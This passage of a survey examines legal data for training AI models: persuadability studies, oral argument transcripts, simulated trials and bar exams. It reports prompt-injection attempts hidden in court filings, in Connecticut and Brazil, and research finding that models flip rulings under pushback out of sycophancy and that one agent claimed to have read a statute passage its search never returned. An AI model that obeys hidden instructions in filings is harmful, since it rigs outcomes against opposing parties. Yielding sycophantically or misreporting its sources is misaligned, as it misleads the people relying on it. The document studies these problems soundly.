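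A program also labelled the type of reason by searching for standard phrases. For about 91% of 400 sampled grounds, its labels matched those that two legally trained annotators had agreed on. One type, defective reasoning, is especially relevant to justification because it includes failing to answer a party's submissions. Pairs in which the Court sets aside a decision for that failure show a higher court enforcing the duty to answer the losing party.

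The dataset is weakest on arguments that lost. About 32% of the pairs lack the text of the ground, and almost all of these are rejections. The Court can reject a ground without giving reasons, and it often moves the text of such grounds to an annex. The pairs also leave out the opposing party's reply, so a model trained on them gets only the complaint and the ruling.

### How far advocacy moves a model

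A model that reads both briefs might favour the side with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They treated the dissents as evidence that both sides had a respectable case.

Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words. Twenty models, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately, then decided the cases. For each case, they received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, written by different advocates. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so the strength of the cases should roughly even out across advocates, and a model unmoved by advocacy would favour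 each advocate about half the time.

If two advocates win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* contests, the study measures persuadability as |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*. An even split scores zero, and a 75% win rate for one advocate scores 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time. Part of this is due to chance, because the formula counts every gap as positive. With roughly 100 contests per pair, a model that picked winners at random would still score about 0.04.

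The table shows the most lopsided pairing for several deciding models, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, and two follow-up tests. The ranges cover different settings.

| Deciding model | Stronger advocate won | Result changed when the order was reversed | Result changed after hearing only the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the follow-ups) | 66–73% | 11% | 7–11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68–73% | 14–17% | 17–19% |
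| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73–79% | 16–18% | 11–18% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 83–91% | 16–24% | 74–76% |
| GPT-5-nano | 63–72% | 31–58% | 70–82% |

The other columns suggest that GPT-5-nano, a small model, couldn't tell the arguments apart, even though it looks independent in the first column. Its answer changed easily when it got only one side's arguments, and at its lowest reasoning setting, reversing the order of the arguments changed more than half of its results.

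Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments affects all the models. The evidence is weak for Gemini. When shown no arguments, it gave its usual answer about 90% of the time, so two identical runs would often have disagreed in about 10% of cases. The effect is clearer for Claude Sonnet, which gave its usual answer at least 95% of the time.

In a result not shown in the table, Claude Sonnet changed sides 55% to 66% of the time when the researchers showed it its own earlier decision and then an argument against that decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A court clerk could get a different ruling just by questioning the model's first answer.

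### What made the arguments persuasive

Legal content had some effect on which side won. Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, and gave one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but usually by a small margin, and only one result was statistically significant on its own. The choice of advocate also tended to matter more in US cases than in Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis take this as a sign that models respond to substance where they know the law, but they used only five cases per country, so the difference could come from the cases themselves.

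Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of a law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. This may only be because advocates turn to purpose when the wording favors the other side. Making more points helped with the Qwen models but hurt with Gemini 3 Pro.

The models may also have responded to features of the arguments that lawyers would ignore. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and both ranked GPT-5.1 as the best advocate overall. GPT-4o was consistently the least persuasive to the deciding models, but neither graduate ranked it last. However, the graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance, so their judgments are an unreliable standard for evaluating the models.

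### When a judge should change sides

Being moved by a better argument is part of a judge's job, because hearing both parties would be pointless if nothing they said could change the result. Suttle and Lillis accept this and do not claim to know how persuadable a judge should be. They also had no comparison with experienced judges, who may be just as easily swayed by a good lawyer.

Whether a better argument should change the model's ruling depends on what it adds. If the tenant's brief points out that the landlord's list arrived on day 45, after the deadline, the ruling should change. If two versions of the brief both make that point and one is only better written, the model should rule the same way on both. The case is harder when a tenant without a lawyer never mentions the date, although it is in the file. Judges in adversarial systems often leave such points to the parties, but there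 is less justification for a model to overlook the missed deadline when it can read the whole file in seconds.

A fairly simple experiment could separate legal merit from rhetorical skill. Researchers would construct a deposit case in which the rule is known and write four briefs of equal length for the tenant.

| | Plain prose | Polished prose |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the missed deadline | A | B |
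| Makes only weak points | C | D |

The test pairs each of the tenant's briefs with the same landlord's brief, in both orders. The effect of merit is the tenant's average win rate with A and B minus the rate with C and D. The effect of style is the average rate with B and D minus the rate with A and C. A good decision-maker would show no effect of style. If the date is in the file, it should also find the deadline without help, so the effect of merit should be small. Removing the date from the file would test whether the model uses an argument it needs.

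This design does not work for hard cases, where nobody knows which argument should win. In those cases, lawyers could reduce each brief to a neutral list of its points and authorities, and the model could decide from the lists alone. If one side's advantage disappeared, it must have come from presentation. Experienced judges could decide the same cases from the same briefs to provide the missing human comparison.

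### Writing for the model

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, think courts that use models should expect lawyers to draft submissions that trigger a favourable assessment. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports a crude attempt by a man representing himself in Connecticut, who hid text in a filing telling any AI system to side with him. The court did not use AI to process documents, and a person there noticed the odd white space. Judge Walter Spader Jr. compared the tactic to secretly contacting a juror, because anything meant to influence a decision should be said openly, where the other side can respond. The man lost the right to file electronically, which SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes as probably the first such sanction by a US court. In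 Brazil, a court's AI caught a similar attempt, which cost the lawyers $16,000 in fines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

Hidden text is easier to deal with than visible text tuned to a model, because software can compare what a page displays with what a program would read from it. Lawyers have always written with particular judges in mind, but they cannot test 200 drafts on a judge before filing one. They can with a public model, and every sentence in the most effective draft could be true. *Generative Gap Filling* recommends severe penalties for underhanded manipulation, which it likens to bribing an expert, but a lawyer who files the most effective of several honest drafts does not seem to break any rule.

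Engel and colleagues tried to constrain models by making them reason through established legal doctrine. Supplying the relevant doctrine brought the models' outcomes and reasons closer to those of the European Court of Human Rights. However, the models worked from case descriptions on the Court's own website, so the experiment does not show whether the method would still work if the models were given a slanted brief.

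Tuned briefs could also contaminate training data. If they won because of a model's quirks, a new model rewarded for picking the winning brief would learn the same quirks. A developer could instead tune briefs against an early version of the model, have lawyers decide the cases from neutral summaries, and train the next version on the lawyers' decisions.

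## Oral argument and moot court transcripts

In many appeals, judges read the briefs and then question each side's lawyer at a hearing, called oral argument, before writing the opinion. The transcript is often the only public record of judges examining an argument before ruling on it.

### A fish on the street

In *Yates v. United States*, a fishing captain had undersized grouper thrown overboard to hinder a federal investigation. Prosecutors used a law against destroying a "record, document, or tangible object", which was passed after a series of accounting scandals. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (Dickinson, 2023) recounts that Chief Justice John Roberts asked the government's lawyer what would happen if you asked someone on the street whether a fish was any of those things, and Justice Antonin Scalia said, "I don't think you would get a polite answer."

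Roberts's joke had a legal point. A fish is plainly a tangible object, so he was asking whether "tangible object" might mean less at the end of that list than it does alone. The Court ruled for Yates in 2015, and the leading opinion limited the phrase to objects used to record or preserve information. Training on the opinion gives a model that conclusion, and training on the transcript adds the challenge as the government's lawyer first heard it and his attempt to answer.

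Suppose the tenant's lawyer in the deposit case argues that a landlord whose list arrives late always loses. A judge might ask about a landlord who mailed the list on day 25 but whose letter got lost, and then about a tenant who left no forwarding address. If the lawyer accepts an exception for lost letters, this landlord may try to use it, but refusing one makes the rule look harsh. The opinion will probably answer only the questions the case requires, so the transcript gives a model better practice at finding the limits of a rule.

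Judges also ask questions for reasons other than testing an argument. Dickinson lists seven kinds, which seek background facts, clarify a position, explore its limits, support it, criticise it, send a message to other judges, or lighten the mood. Judges ask their questions before they vote, but some may have already made up their minds. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2010), in *Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court*, point out that the justices' private conference after the argument is usually brief, so they may use the hearing to persuade one another. A judge who attacks a lawyer's argument could be checking a doubt or trying to win colleagues' votes, and the transcript does not show which. The questions are still useful, because even a judge seeking votes has to find objections that colleagues would take seriously.

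A bigger limitation is that judges seldom say whether an answer satisfied them. To find out, a developer has to link the exchange to the opinion. Legalytics' *When the Transcript Predicts the Opinion* does something similar for the Supreme Court's 2025–26 term, examining which legal distinctions the justices kept returning to as well as which side seemed to be winning.

### Real hearings and practice hearings

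The US Supreme Court is by far the easiest court to study. It has recorded its arguments since 1955, according to its *Argument Audio* page, and it now posts the recording and transcript on the day of the hearing. Until 2004 the official transcripts labelled every remark from the bench "Question", but the Oyez Project has used voice recognition to identify the speakers back to 1998. Free Law Project (2025), which runs CourtListener, offers searchable transcripts of arguments in the Supreme Court and other federal courts. The European Court of Human Rights has video of hearings but no transcripts, so researchers have had to make their own.

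A single oral argument can run to more than 28,000 words. In the 2025 hearing on President Trump's tariffs, the justices spoke 12,181 words and the lawyers 16,236, according to Empirical SCOTUS's *What Oral Argument Convey About The 2025/2026 Supreme Court Term* (2026).

Moot courts are practice hearings that law students hold as competitions and lawyers use to rehearse real arguments. Transcripts of them are scarce. HeinOnline's *National Moot Court Competition* archive has 113,124 pages of winning briefs, case records and related documents, but its description mentions no hearing transcripts, and there seems to be no large public collection elsewhere. Lawyers rehearsing a live case have good reason to keep the session private, because it is meant to expose the weak points in their argument.

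Competition transcripts would be valuable if law schools recorded and released them. Many teams argue the same case, so a model could compare good and bad answers to much the same question. Judges usually score the advocates rather than the merits of the case, and often explain afterwards what went wrong. A model would also have no court result to predict.

### Counting questions

Transcripts of real arguments come with a result, and the questions give clues to it. Roberts compared 28 Supreme Court cases and found that the justices asked the losing side more questions in 24 of them. He concluded that the secret of advocacy was "simply to get the Court to ask your opponent more questions".

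Epstein and colleagues checked this on 2,952 cases from 1979 to 2007. The petitioner, the side asking the Court to change the lower court's decision, won 62% of them. Petitioners who got fewer questions than their opponents won 71% of the time, and those who got more won 53%. The pattern is real but weak. Petitioners won more than half the time even when they got more questions, so someone who knew only which side got more should still predict a win for the petitioner in every case, and would do no better than the majority baseline.

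Predictions improve when they draw on more than the number of questions a justice asks. Dickinson used nearly 1,400 cases from 1998 to 2015 to build a model of each justice from the number, timing and tone of the justice's questions and the phrases in them. Together the models predicted 73% of votes correctly. Assuming that every justice votes for the petitioner was right 61% of the time, and predicting from question counts alone was right 58% of the time.

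Many of the most predictive phrases had nothing to do with the subject of the case. When Justice Elena Kagan said "let me make sure I understand", it was a good sign for the lawyer. "Would you clarify one thing" was a bad sign from Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, although "may I ask you to clarify" was a good one. Some predictive phrases contained an advocate's name, such as Paul Clement, which is the same kind of shortcut as Model C's use of the law firm's name.

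In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) fine-tuned a newer model on 15 years of Supreme Court decisions, filings and arguments, then tested it on the term that began in October 2024. It correctly predicted 74% of votes and 82% of case results. The leading human forecasting contest did better on votes that term (80%) but worse on cases (76%). Stiglitz also trained a version without the oral arguments. Including them greatly improved predictions for Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor, but hardly improved them for Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett.

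The prediction model learned, among other patterns, that Thomas, who says little at argument, tends to vote to reverse when Sotomayor criticises the respondent, the side defending the lower court's decision. This may help predict the result, but a model acting as the judge would have to come up with its own questions, without any from colleagues to read.

### Simulating a justice's next question

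*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can generate the kinds of questions judges ask at oral argument. The researchers wanted to help lawyers who cannot afford to hire former judges for a rehearsal. They lacked moot court data, so they used transcripts from 62 recent Supreme Court cases, divided into 168 sections that each began with a lawyer's opening statement. A simulator received the facts, the legal question, the argument so far and the name of a justice, and had to write what that justice would say next.

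The main comparison included eight simulators. Five were models that worked from a prompt alone. The basic prompt told the model to act as the justice, a second added a profile of the justice's legal philosophy, and a third asked for a tough moot court judge who would catch even small logical errors. The other three simulators were three of the same models run as agents, which could take up to ten steps to search the case files or look up the justice's voting record before replying.

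| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Realism, judged by people comparing pairs of remarks | Four of the eight simulators had higher win rates than the real justices |
| Objecting when the lawyer is rude to the court | Less than 40% of the time |
| Objecting to political provocation | Less than 10% |
| Objecting when the lawyer switches sides | Less than 10% |
| Touching on the legal issues the real justices raised | Five of the eight covered more than 60% |
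| Covering every part of those issues | At best 41% |
| Variety of questions | Mostly one or two types, while the justices' questions were more evenly spread |
| Catching planted logical flaws | The best simulators caught over 80% for seven of ten types of flaw |
| Tone | More combative than the real justices |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably do better on several of these tests.

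The realism result is less impressive than it sounds because the real remarks had a win rate of only 41%, close to the 42% average for all nine sources. The average is below 50% because neither remark got a win when the annotators, law students and graduate researchers, thought both were bad. Real justices also spend some of their turns on procedure, and an annotator may prefer a pointed legal question to a remark about logistics.

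Each simulator wrote 27 questions in response to an opening statement, three for each of the nine justices, and the issue coverage test did not penalise irrelevant ones. That suits a lawyer who wants to prepare for anything, but the test doesn't measure how well a simulator chooses which questions to ask, as a judge with half an hour must.

### A lawyer who changes sides

The simulators did worst on the test in which a lawyer abandons their own case. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 such remarks and insert them into real arguments. In one immigration case, the government's lawyer suddenly calls for more judicial review, so that everyone gets a day in court regardless of immigration status. A judge would want to know why the government had changed its position. The researchers attribute the simulators' failure to object to sycophancy, which also appeared in the study of persuadability.

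The researchers' own examples suggest that the true failure rate may be lower. In a Gemini reply they print as a case of sycophancy, the simulated justice restates the government's view according to its brief and "your argument until a moment ago", then asks, "Is that still your position?" This politely points out that the lawyer has changed sides, and is probably what a good judge would say. The reply they print as a successful objection, from Llama 3.3, corrects the lawyer's account of the Supreme Court's role but never mentions the change of side. The model that graded the replies may have judged them by how indignant they sounded. The researchers checked their graders against people on only 144 samples across several tests.

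The planted flaws are a clearer test, because the grader received an explanation of each error and had to decide whether the simulated justice had challenged it. In an employment case, the lawyer claimed that a worker would always face discrimination because she belonged to a majority group. Gemini's response challenged the word "always" and questioned whether group membership was enough to support a claim. The simulators were much worse at detecting when a lawyer generalised from a poor sample or confused percentages with absolute numbers.

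Searching the case files helped the agents catch misstatements of law, but adding web search did not reliably help. Sometimes an agent said it had looked at a statute's text when its search results did not contain the relevant passage. A lawyer practising against that agent might prepare for a provision that does not exist.

### Realistic questions that test nothing

A remark can be realistic but useless for testing an argument. "Thank you, counsel" would fit almost any transcript. So would asking the tenant's lawyer how the court should define ordinary wear, a sensible question that any prepared lawyer can answer at length without risk. If the photographs show a cigarette burn, a harder question is whether it counts as ordinary wear, because the lawyer must either stretch the rule to cover the burn or risk losing the point.

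Tone is no better as a guide, because a model can call an argument "breathtaking" without finding anything wrong with it. The simulators were more combative than the justices but did not challenge most of the bad behaviour.

A more direct measure would use pairs of arguments that differ in one respect, like the constructed cases. Suppose one version of the tenant's argument counts the 30 days correctly and the other starts from the wrong date. A good question should be easy for the first lawyer to answer and hard for the second. Developers could reward a model for asking such questions, whether or not a real justice would have asked them. They would need lawyers to check the answers at first, since a confident reply can hide the mistake.

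Models can also practise answering judges' questions as an advocate would. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes how the lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from a case he had argued, then had it answer the justices' actual questions. Many of its answers sounded plausible, but it sometimes missed the point of a question. The exercise is promising for training because the justices chose those questions to probe the case, and a lawyer can compare the model's answers with the ones given in court.

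### Trials between models

Since the number of real hearings is limited, some researchers have models simulate them. *AgentCourt* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,000 Chinese civil trials, each based only on the claim and the defence from a real case. Copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the judge, the clerk, the parties and their lawyers. After each trial, the lawyers wrote notes on the case, the statutes cited and the tactics that worked, which they could look up in later trials. Any improvement came from these notes, because the model itself did not change.

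To test whether the notes helped, Chen and colleagues wrote 124 multiple-choice questions about courtroom exchanges, using the same small model and a team of senior lawyers to check them. GPT-4o-mini answered 65 correctly without the notes and 80 with them. It answered 72 correctly when it could search a database of cases instead, and the eight-question difference between the notes and the database could easily be chance. Lawyers who compared the courtroom arguments for legal knowledge preferred the version with notes to the one with the database 70% of the time. They preferred the notes from 1,000 trials to those from 500 only 52.5% of the time, so the last 500 trials seem to have added little.

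The notes on statutes came from what the simulated lawyers said in court and from a model's reflections on it. If a lawyer misremembered an article of the civil code and nobody objected, the mistake could go into the notes and reappear in later trials.

*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SimCourt, a simulation of criminal trials in which the participants can search statutes and past cases. The simulated trial follows the stages of a Chinese one, from checking the defendant's identity to the defendant's final statement, and ends with a written judgment. The researchers compared the simulated sentences with those in 200 real cases. Their results table also includes a rival method that retrieves and analyses similar cases but holds no hearing.

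| Measure | SimCourt | SimCourt without the hearing | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison term in the right legal range | 88.0% | 87.0% | 82.5% |
| Average error in the prison term | 35% | 41% | 54% |
| Right about whether to grant probation | 73.0% | 50.5% | 69.0% |
| Right about whether to impose a fine | 83.5% | 68.0% | 72.5% |

The hearing made a large difference to probation but almost none to the legal range. One explanation is that a defence lawyer raises reasons for leniency, such as a confession, that the model might otherwise overlook. But the rival method did nearly as well on probation without a hearing, so arguing may matter less than putting more effort into the question. The researchers did not test a single model that wrote an equally long analysis on its own.

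These scores also measure only agreement with the real sentence. *Ready Jurist One* (2025), another simulated court, likewise ends with the judge agent predicting the judgment. To assess the hearings themselves, Zhang, Li and colleagues asked three people who had passed China's legal qualification exam to compare SimCourt's trials with transcripts of 20 real ones. The evaluators preferred the simulated judge overall in 19 cases and the simulated lawyers in all 20.

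That does not make the simulated lawyers better than real ones. The real trials lasted 37 minutes on average, and a lawyer whose client has confessed may sensibly say little. In one firearms case, the real defence lawyer accepted the prosecution's proposed sentence and asked for probation, while the simulated one argued at length for a shorter term. The evaluators may have rewarded fuller speeches, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* seem to have rewarded longer answers.

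SimCourt did worst on the rules that protect defendants. Evaluators preferred it on the lawfulness of the prosecutor's questioning in only 40% of cases, and called most of the rest a draw. In a drug case, the simulated prosecutor asked leading questions and the simulated judge did not step in. The real judge had the defendant's statement handed over so the defendant could confirm the signature. A model trained on such hearings could learn to argue fluently but skip the steps that make a trial fair.

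A simulated hearing also cannot uncover new facts. A real witness may reveal under questioning that the landlord's list sat in a drawer for two weeks, but a model playing that witness can only repeat the file or make something up. The simulation can bring out knowledge the model has but would not have used in a single answer, and retrieval can add law it did not know. Both could produce useful training text, provided that something outside the simulation checks it. A verdict from another copy of the same model is a poor check, because advocacy can sway models and the copies are likely to share mistakes.

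Constructed cases would provide a better test of simulated hearings. A developer could hide a missed deadline in the file of a deposit case and compare how often the participants in a simulated hearing find it with how often a single model does when it reads the same file and writes the same number of words. If the participants find it more often, the hearing transcript contains reasoning worth training on. If not, the developer could use the single model instead.

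## Bar exam questions and answers

Bar examiners were inventing legal disputes long before AI researchers were. In most of the United States, law graduates have to pass a bar exam to become lawyers, and its questions about these disputes have agreed answers. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the three parts of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share.

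| Part | Task | Points | What it could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 questions in six hours | 200 | Rules and exceptions, with an answer key |
| Essays | Six questions, 30 minutes each | 120 | Practice at spotting issues, model answers, graders' notes |
| Performance test | Two practical tasks, 90 minutes each | 80 | Practice at working from a file |

Essay graders get guidelines for telling better answers from worse ones, and a "point sheet" setting out the issues and the analysis the drafters intended. Unlike a rubric taken from a judgment, a point sheet can cover every issue the drafters put in the question, including those that do not change the result. Some states also publish good answers by real candidates.

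In the performance test, candidates receive a file of facts and a small library of law, and use only those to write a document such as a memo. The law may contradict what they know, and the instructions are to read even familiar cases "as if they all were new to you". A model trained on such tasks would practise using the law provided, which is useful because models readily recall famous opinions.

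New questions in this format will probably stop appearing soon. According to NCBE (2026), which writes the exam, ten jurisdictions had switched to its successor, the NextGen exam, by July 2026, and the rest of the country is due to follow over the next two years.

### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a bar exam score of 298 out of 400 for GPT-4, around the 90th percentile. Katz and colleagues, who ran the exam, reported 297. The pass mark is between 260 and 273, depending on the state. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 68% for the average student, and earned 4.2 out of 6 on the essays.

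In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez (2023) repeated the multiple-choice test and got almost the same result (75.6%), but disputed GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile ranking. That ranking seems to come from a chart of February results in Illinois, and most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Written parts |
|---|---|---|
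| February candidates in Illinois | 90th percentile | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th or 48th (the paper gives both) | 15th |

No official percentiles exist, so Martínez estimated the last two rows by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The average for first-time candidates is about 287.6, only ten points below GPT-4's score. The pass rate gives the standard deviation, (*x* − μ)/*z*, where *x* is the pass mark, μ is the average and *z* is the point on a standard bell curve below which the failing share of candidates lies. GPT-4's estimated percentile of 62 implies a standard deviation of about 34 points, so its score was less than a third of a standard deviation above the average.

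The written score is also the least certain. Two members of Katz's team graded the essays by comparing them with published good answers, whose own marks are unknown, and did not use the official guidelines. Martínez adds that the graders had no reported training as bar examiners, did not grade blind at first, and skipped the usual calibration, in which graders practise on 30 essays until their marks agree. Katz's team also gave GPT-4 each essay question one part at a time because it wrote more detailed answers that way.

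Katz and colleagues say they graded conservatively and asked peers to check samples. Martínez accepts that GPT-4 would have passed anyway, since it scored 28 points above the usual pass mark. But if its written score was nine points too high, it would fall from the 42nd to about the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written parts.

Newer models get most of the multiple-choice questions right. In Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026), ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 88.5% and 93.5% on 200 questions. These scores come from a press release for a competing product, so the company had no incentive to exaggerate them.

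### One question, four options

*GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example a short problem from the Greek bar exam that is easy to turn into a multiple-choice question. Antonis went to his dermatologist, Ioannis, to have skin tags removed. Ioannis's assistant, Penelope, burned Antonis's face with pure acetic acid because the bottle was mislabeled. Article 914 of the Greek Civil Code requires anyone who unlawfully causes damage to compensate the victim. Article 922 makes employers liable for unlawful damage their employees cause during work. Who is liable to Antonis?

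- A. Only Penelope, because she applied the acid.
- B. Only Ioannis, because he employs her.
- C. Both of them.
- D. Neither, because it was an accident.

The official answer is C, that both are liable. The key alone teaches a model to choose C on these facts, which it could do without using either article. It could rule out the options with "only" and "neither" because they sound too absolute, and infer that somebody is liable because the question asks who is, which leaves C.

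A written explanation of each wrong option supplies the missing law and suggests how to change the problem so that the option becomes correct.

| Option | Why it is wrong | A change that would make it right |
|---|---|---|
| A | It ignores article 922. Penelope was at work | Penelope treats Antonis at her own home, as a private favour |
| B | Article 922 adds a second person to sue and does not release the first | A statute protects employees from such claims |
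| D | Carelessness is enough, even if nobody meant any harm | The supplier mislabelled the bottle and nobody at the clinic could have noticed |

Each change produces a near miss, the kind of case that taught small networks the conditions of a welfare benefit. A model that chose C for its wording would still choose it if Penelope had treated Antonis as a private favour. A developer who pays for explanations therefore also gets new test questions, but only if the scoring uses the explanations. *EvidenceRL* (2026) prompts a model to explain why the rule does or does not apply to each option, but the accuracy score depends only on the letter it chooses.

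### How short lists of options hide mistakes

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the answer options help a model. The dataset has 7,537 questions based on 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. For 385 of the questions, a model had to say which of five statements were correct. The study kept the statements the same and varied the number of answer options.

| Options | Random guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A model that judges each statement correctly 81% of the time |
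|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 69% | 71% |
| 8 | 13% | 52% | 56% |
| 16 | 6% | 45% | 43% |
| 32 | 3% | 36% | 35% |

Fan and colleagues take the falling scores as a sign of guessing and reliance on spurious cues. The last column, a calculation that is not in their paper, suggests that adding options could itself lower the scores. Five statements can be true or false in 32 combinations. When all 32 are options, the model must judge every statement correctly, and if it has a 0.81 chance of judging each one correctly, its chance of getting all five right is 0.81⁵, or about 0.35. When there are only four options and the model misjudges one statement, its combination is often not among them and the closest option is the right answer. The calculation assumes that the model picks the closest option and that its mistakes are independent.

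This explanation reflects better on the model, but the problem for training remains. With four options, about half of the imaginary model's correct answers involve at least one misjudged statement, and an outcome reward would still treat those answers as correct. Using more options would help, and newer models still get many of these harder questions wrong. On the full set of 16-option questions, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4%.

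### Written answers in Greece and Switzerland

GreekBarBench has 310 questions with no answer options. A model answers in its own words, citing numbered facts and articles of the Greek codes. It receives the chapters that contain the right articles, along with many irrelevant ones. A later version, *GreekBarRetrieval* (2026), tests whether a system can find the articles among 6,308 candidates.

A model grader gives each answer separate scores out of ten for its use of the facts, the articles it cites and its analysis. An answer to the dermatologist problem that said only "both are liable" would reach the right result but lose marks for citing no articles. Every model scored lowest on articles. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 8.7 for facts, 8.2 for articles and 8.4 for analysis.

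Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.40 overall, above the average human candidate (7.78) but below the top 5% (8.87). Chlapanis and colleagues warn that the comparison is rough, because official examiners graded the human candidates while a model graded the models' answers. When two Greek lawyers graded answers to the 2024 exam, every model they graded scored below the average candidate. They did not grade Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its lead over the average candidate may depend on the grader.

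The lawyers also helped to improve the grader by highlighting the passages of each official answer that mattered for each mark and the few words an answer had to include. With the highlights, GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with the lawyers rose from 0.72 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two lawyers agreed with each other at 0.85. Some other graders agreed less with the lawyers, including Gemma 3 27B, which fell from 0.82 to 0.75.

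This scale measures whether a grader ranks whole models in the right order, based on many answers from each. Reinforcement learning compares single answers to the same question, so the grader must also rank those correctly.

Fan and colleagues tested the grading of single answers. Three legal experts and three models marked the same 50 answers to LEXam's open questions, and the lowest of the three models' marks was used. This mark was compared with each expert's mark to see which was closer to the average of the other two experts' marks. The models' mark was closer in 34 to 37 of the 50 cases, depending on the expert. A grader can do well on this test partly by avoiding extreme marks, but the result is still encouraging for exams that come with a professor's reference answer. Graded this way, GPT-5 scored 70.2 out of 100 on the open questions, the highest of 35 models.

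### The top candidate in India

*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger difference between choosing an answer and writing one. Models answered 6,218 multiple-choice questions from Indian exams, including the first round of two exams that recruit judges in Delhi. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 182.5 out of 200 on one of these, while the top human candidates averaged 162.7. On the other, the model averaged 139.4 and the top candidates averaged 114.1.

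They then used the exam for lawyers who want to file cases in India's Supreme Court. Five lawyers who had passed it marked answers by Gemini and by the top candidate of 2023, without being told which was which. The table shows the average marks they gave.

| Paper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Top candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice and procedure | 68.4 | 81.6 |
| Advocacy and ethics | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| Leading cases | 62.4 | 74.4 |

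All five graders gave the human the higher total. Juvekar and colleagues call the result on the leading cases exam paper a statistical tie, but four of the five graders put the human 12 to 18 points ahead. The researchers left out a fourth exam paper, on drafting, after an examiner found Gemini's trial attempt too far from the required format to mark.

Scoring below the best candidate in the country is hardly a failure, but the graders' complaints are relevant to justification. The models left out controlling precedents, or named the right case without saying why it mattered to the problem. Some answers discussed points that the question took for granted. The graders also noticed an "AI-sounding" style, and some answers opened with phrases such as "As an aspiring Advocate on Record", so the graders could probably often guess which answers came from a model and may have been prejudiced against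 them.

Newer models, or at least the best of them, have narrowed the gap on written exams. *GPBam* (2026) tested 32 models on essays in German public law. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 out of 100 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.1, while the median model scored 30.2. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 20 out of 30 on Thai bar essays. The pass mark was 15 points, and only 15 of the 42 students reached it.

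Progress may be slower near the top of the scale. *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (Blair-Stanek and Tobin, 2026) reports that University of Maryland professors graded GPT-5.5 on the same curve as their students. Its grades ranged from B+ to A+, while those of OpenAI's o3 had ranged from B to A+ a year earlier. None of these studies repeats the comparison with India's top candidate, so it is unclear whether that gap has closed.

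### From exams to cases

Training on old exam papers can improve results on new ones. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a small Japanese model, was trained on 150 answers to earlier bar exam questions, among other data. Its score rose by 12 points out of 175 on the 2026 exam and by 6 on the 2024 exam. Either gain could be due to chance, but a smaller improvement on 3,460 other exam questions was statistically significant. Retrieval helped more, adding 17 to 25 points. In constitutional law, the trained model got 49% of the points, no better than before training.

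*Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) also describes training on earlier exams and testing on a later one. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on exam answers and then tests it on real cases.

The closest evidence is a comparison of scores in *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 28 models on 861 exam questions from four countries and on 276 prompts drawn from 56 Chinese judgments. Each prompt gave the facts and one issue, and asked the model either to support or to oppose the court's decision on that issue. Models that did well on the exams also tended to do well on the cases, with a correlation of 0.82.

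Part of that correlation comes from a single weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored far below the others on both the exams and the cases. Without it, the correlation in the published scores is 0.72. General ability could explain most of what remains, since a stronger model will usually do better at both tasks whatever its training data. There are exceptions, such as DeepSeek R1, which beat DeepSeek V3.2 by 5.7 points on the exams but scored 1.5 points lower on the cases.

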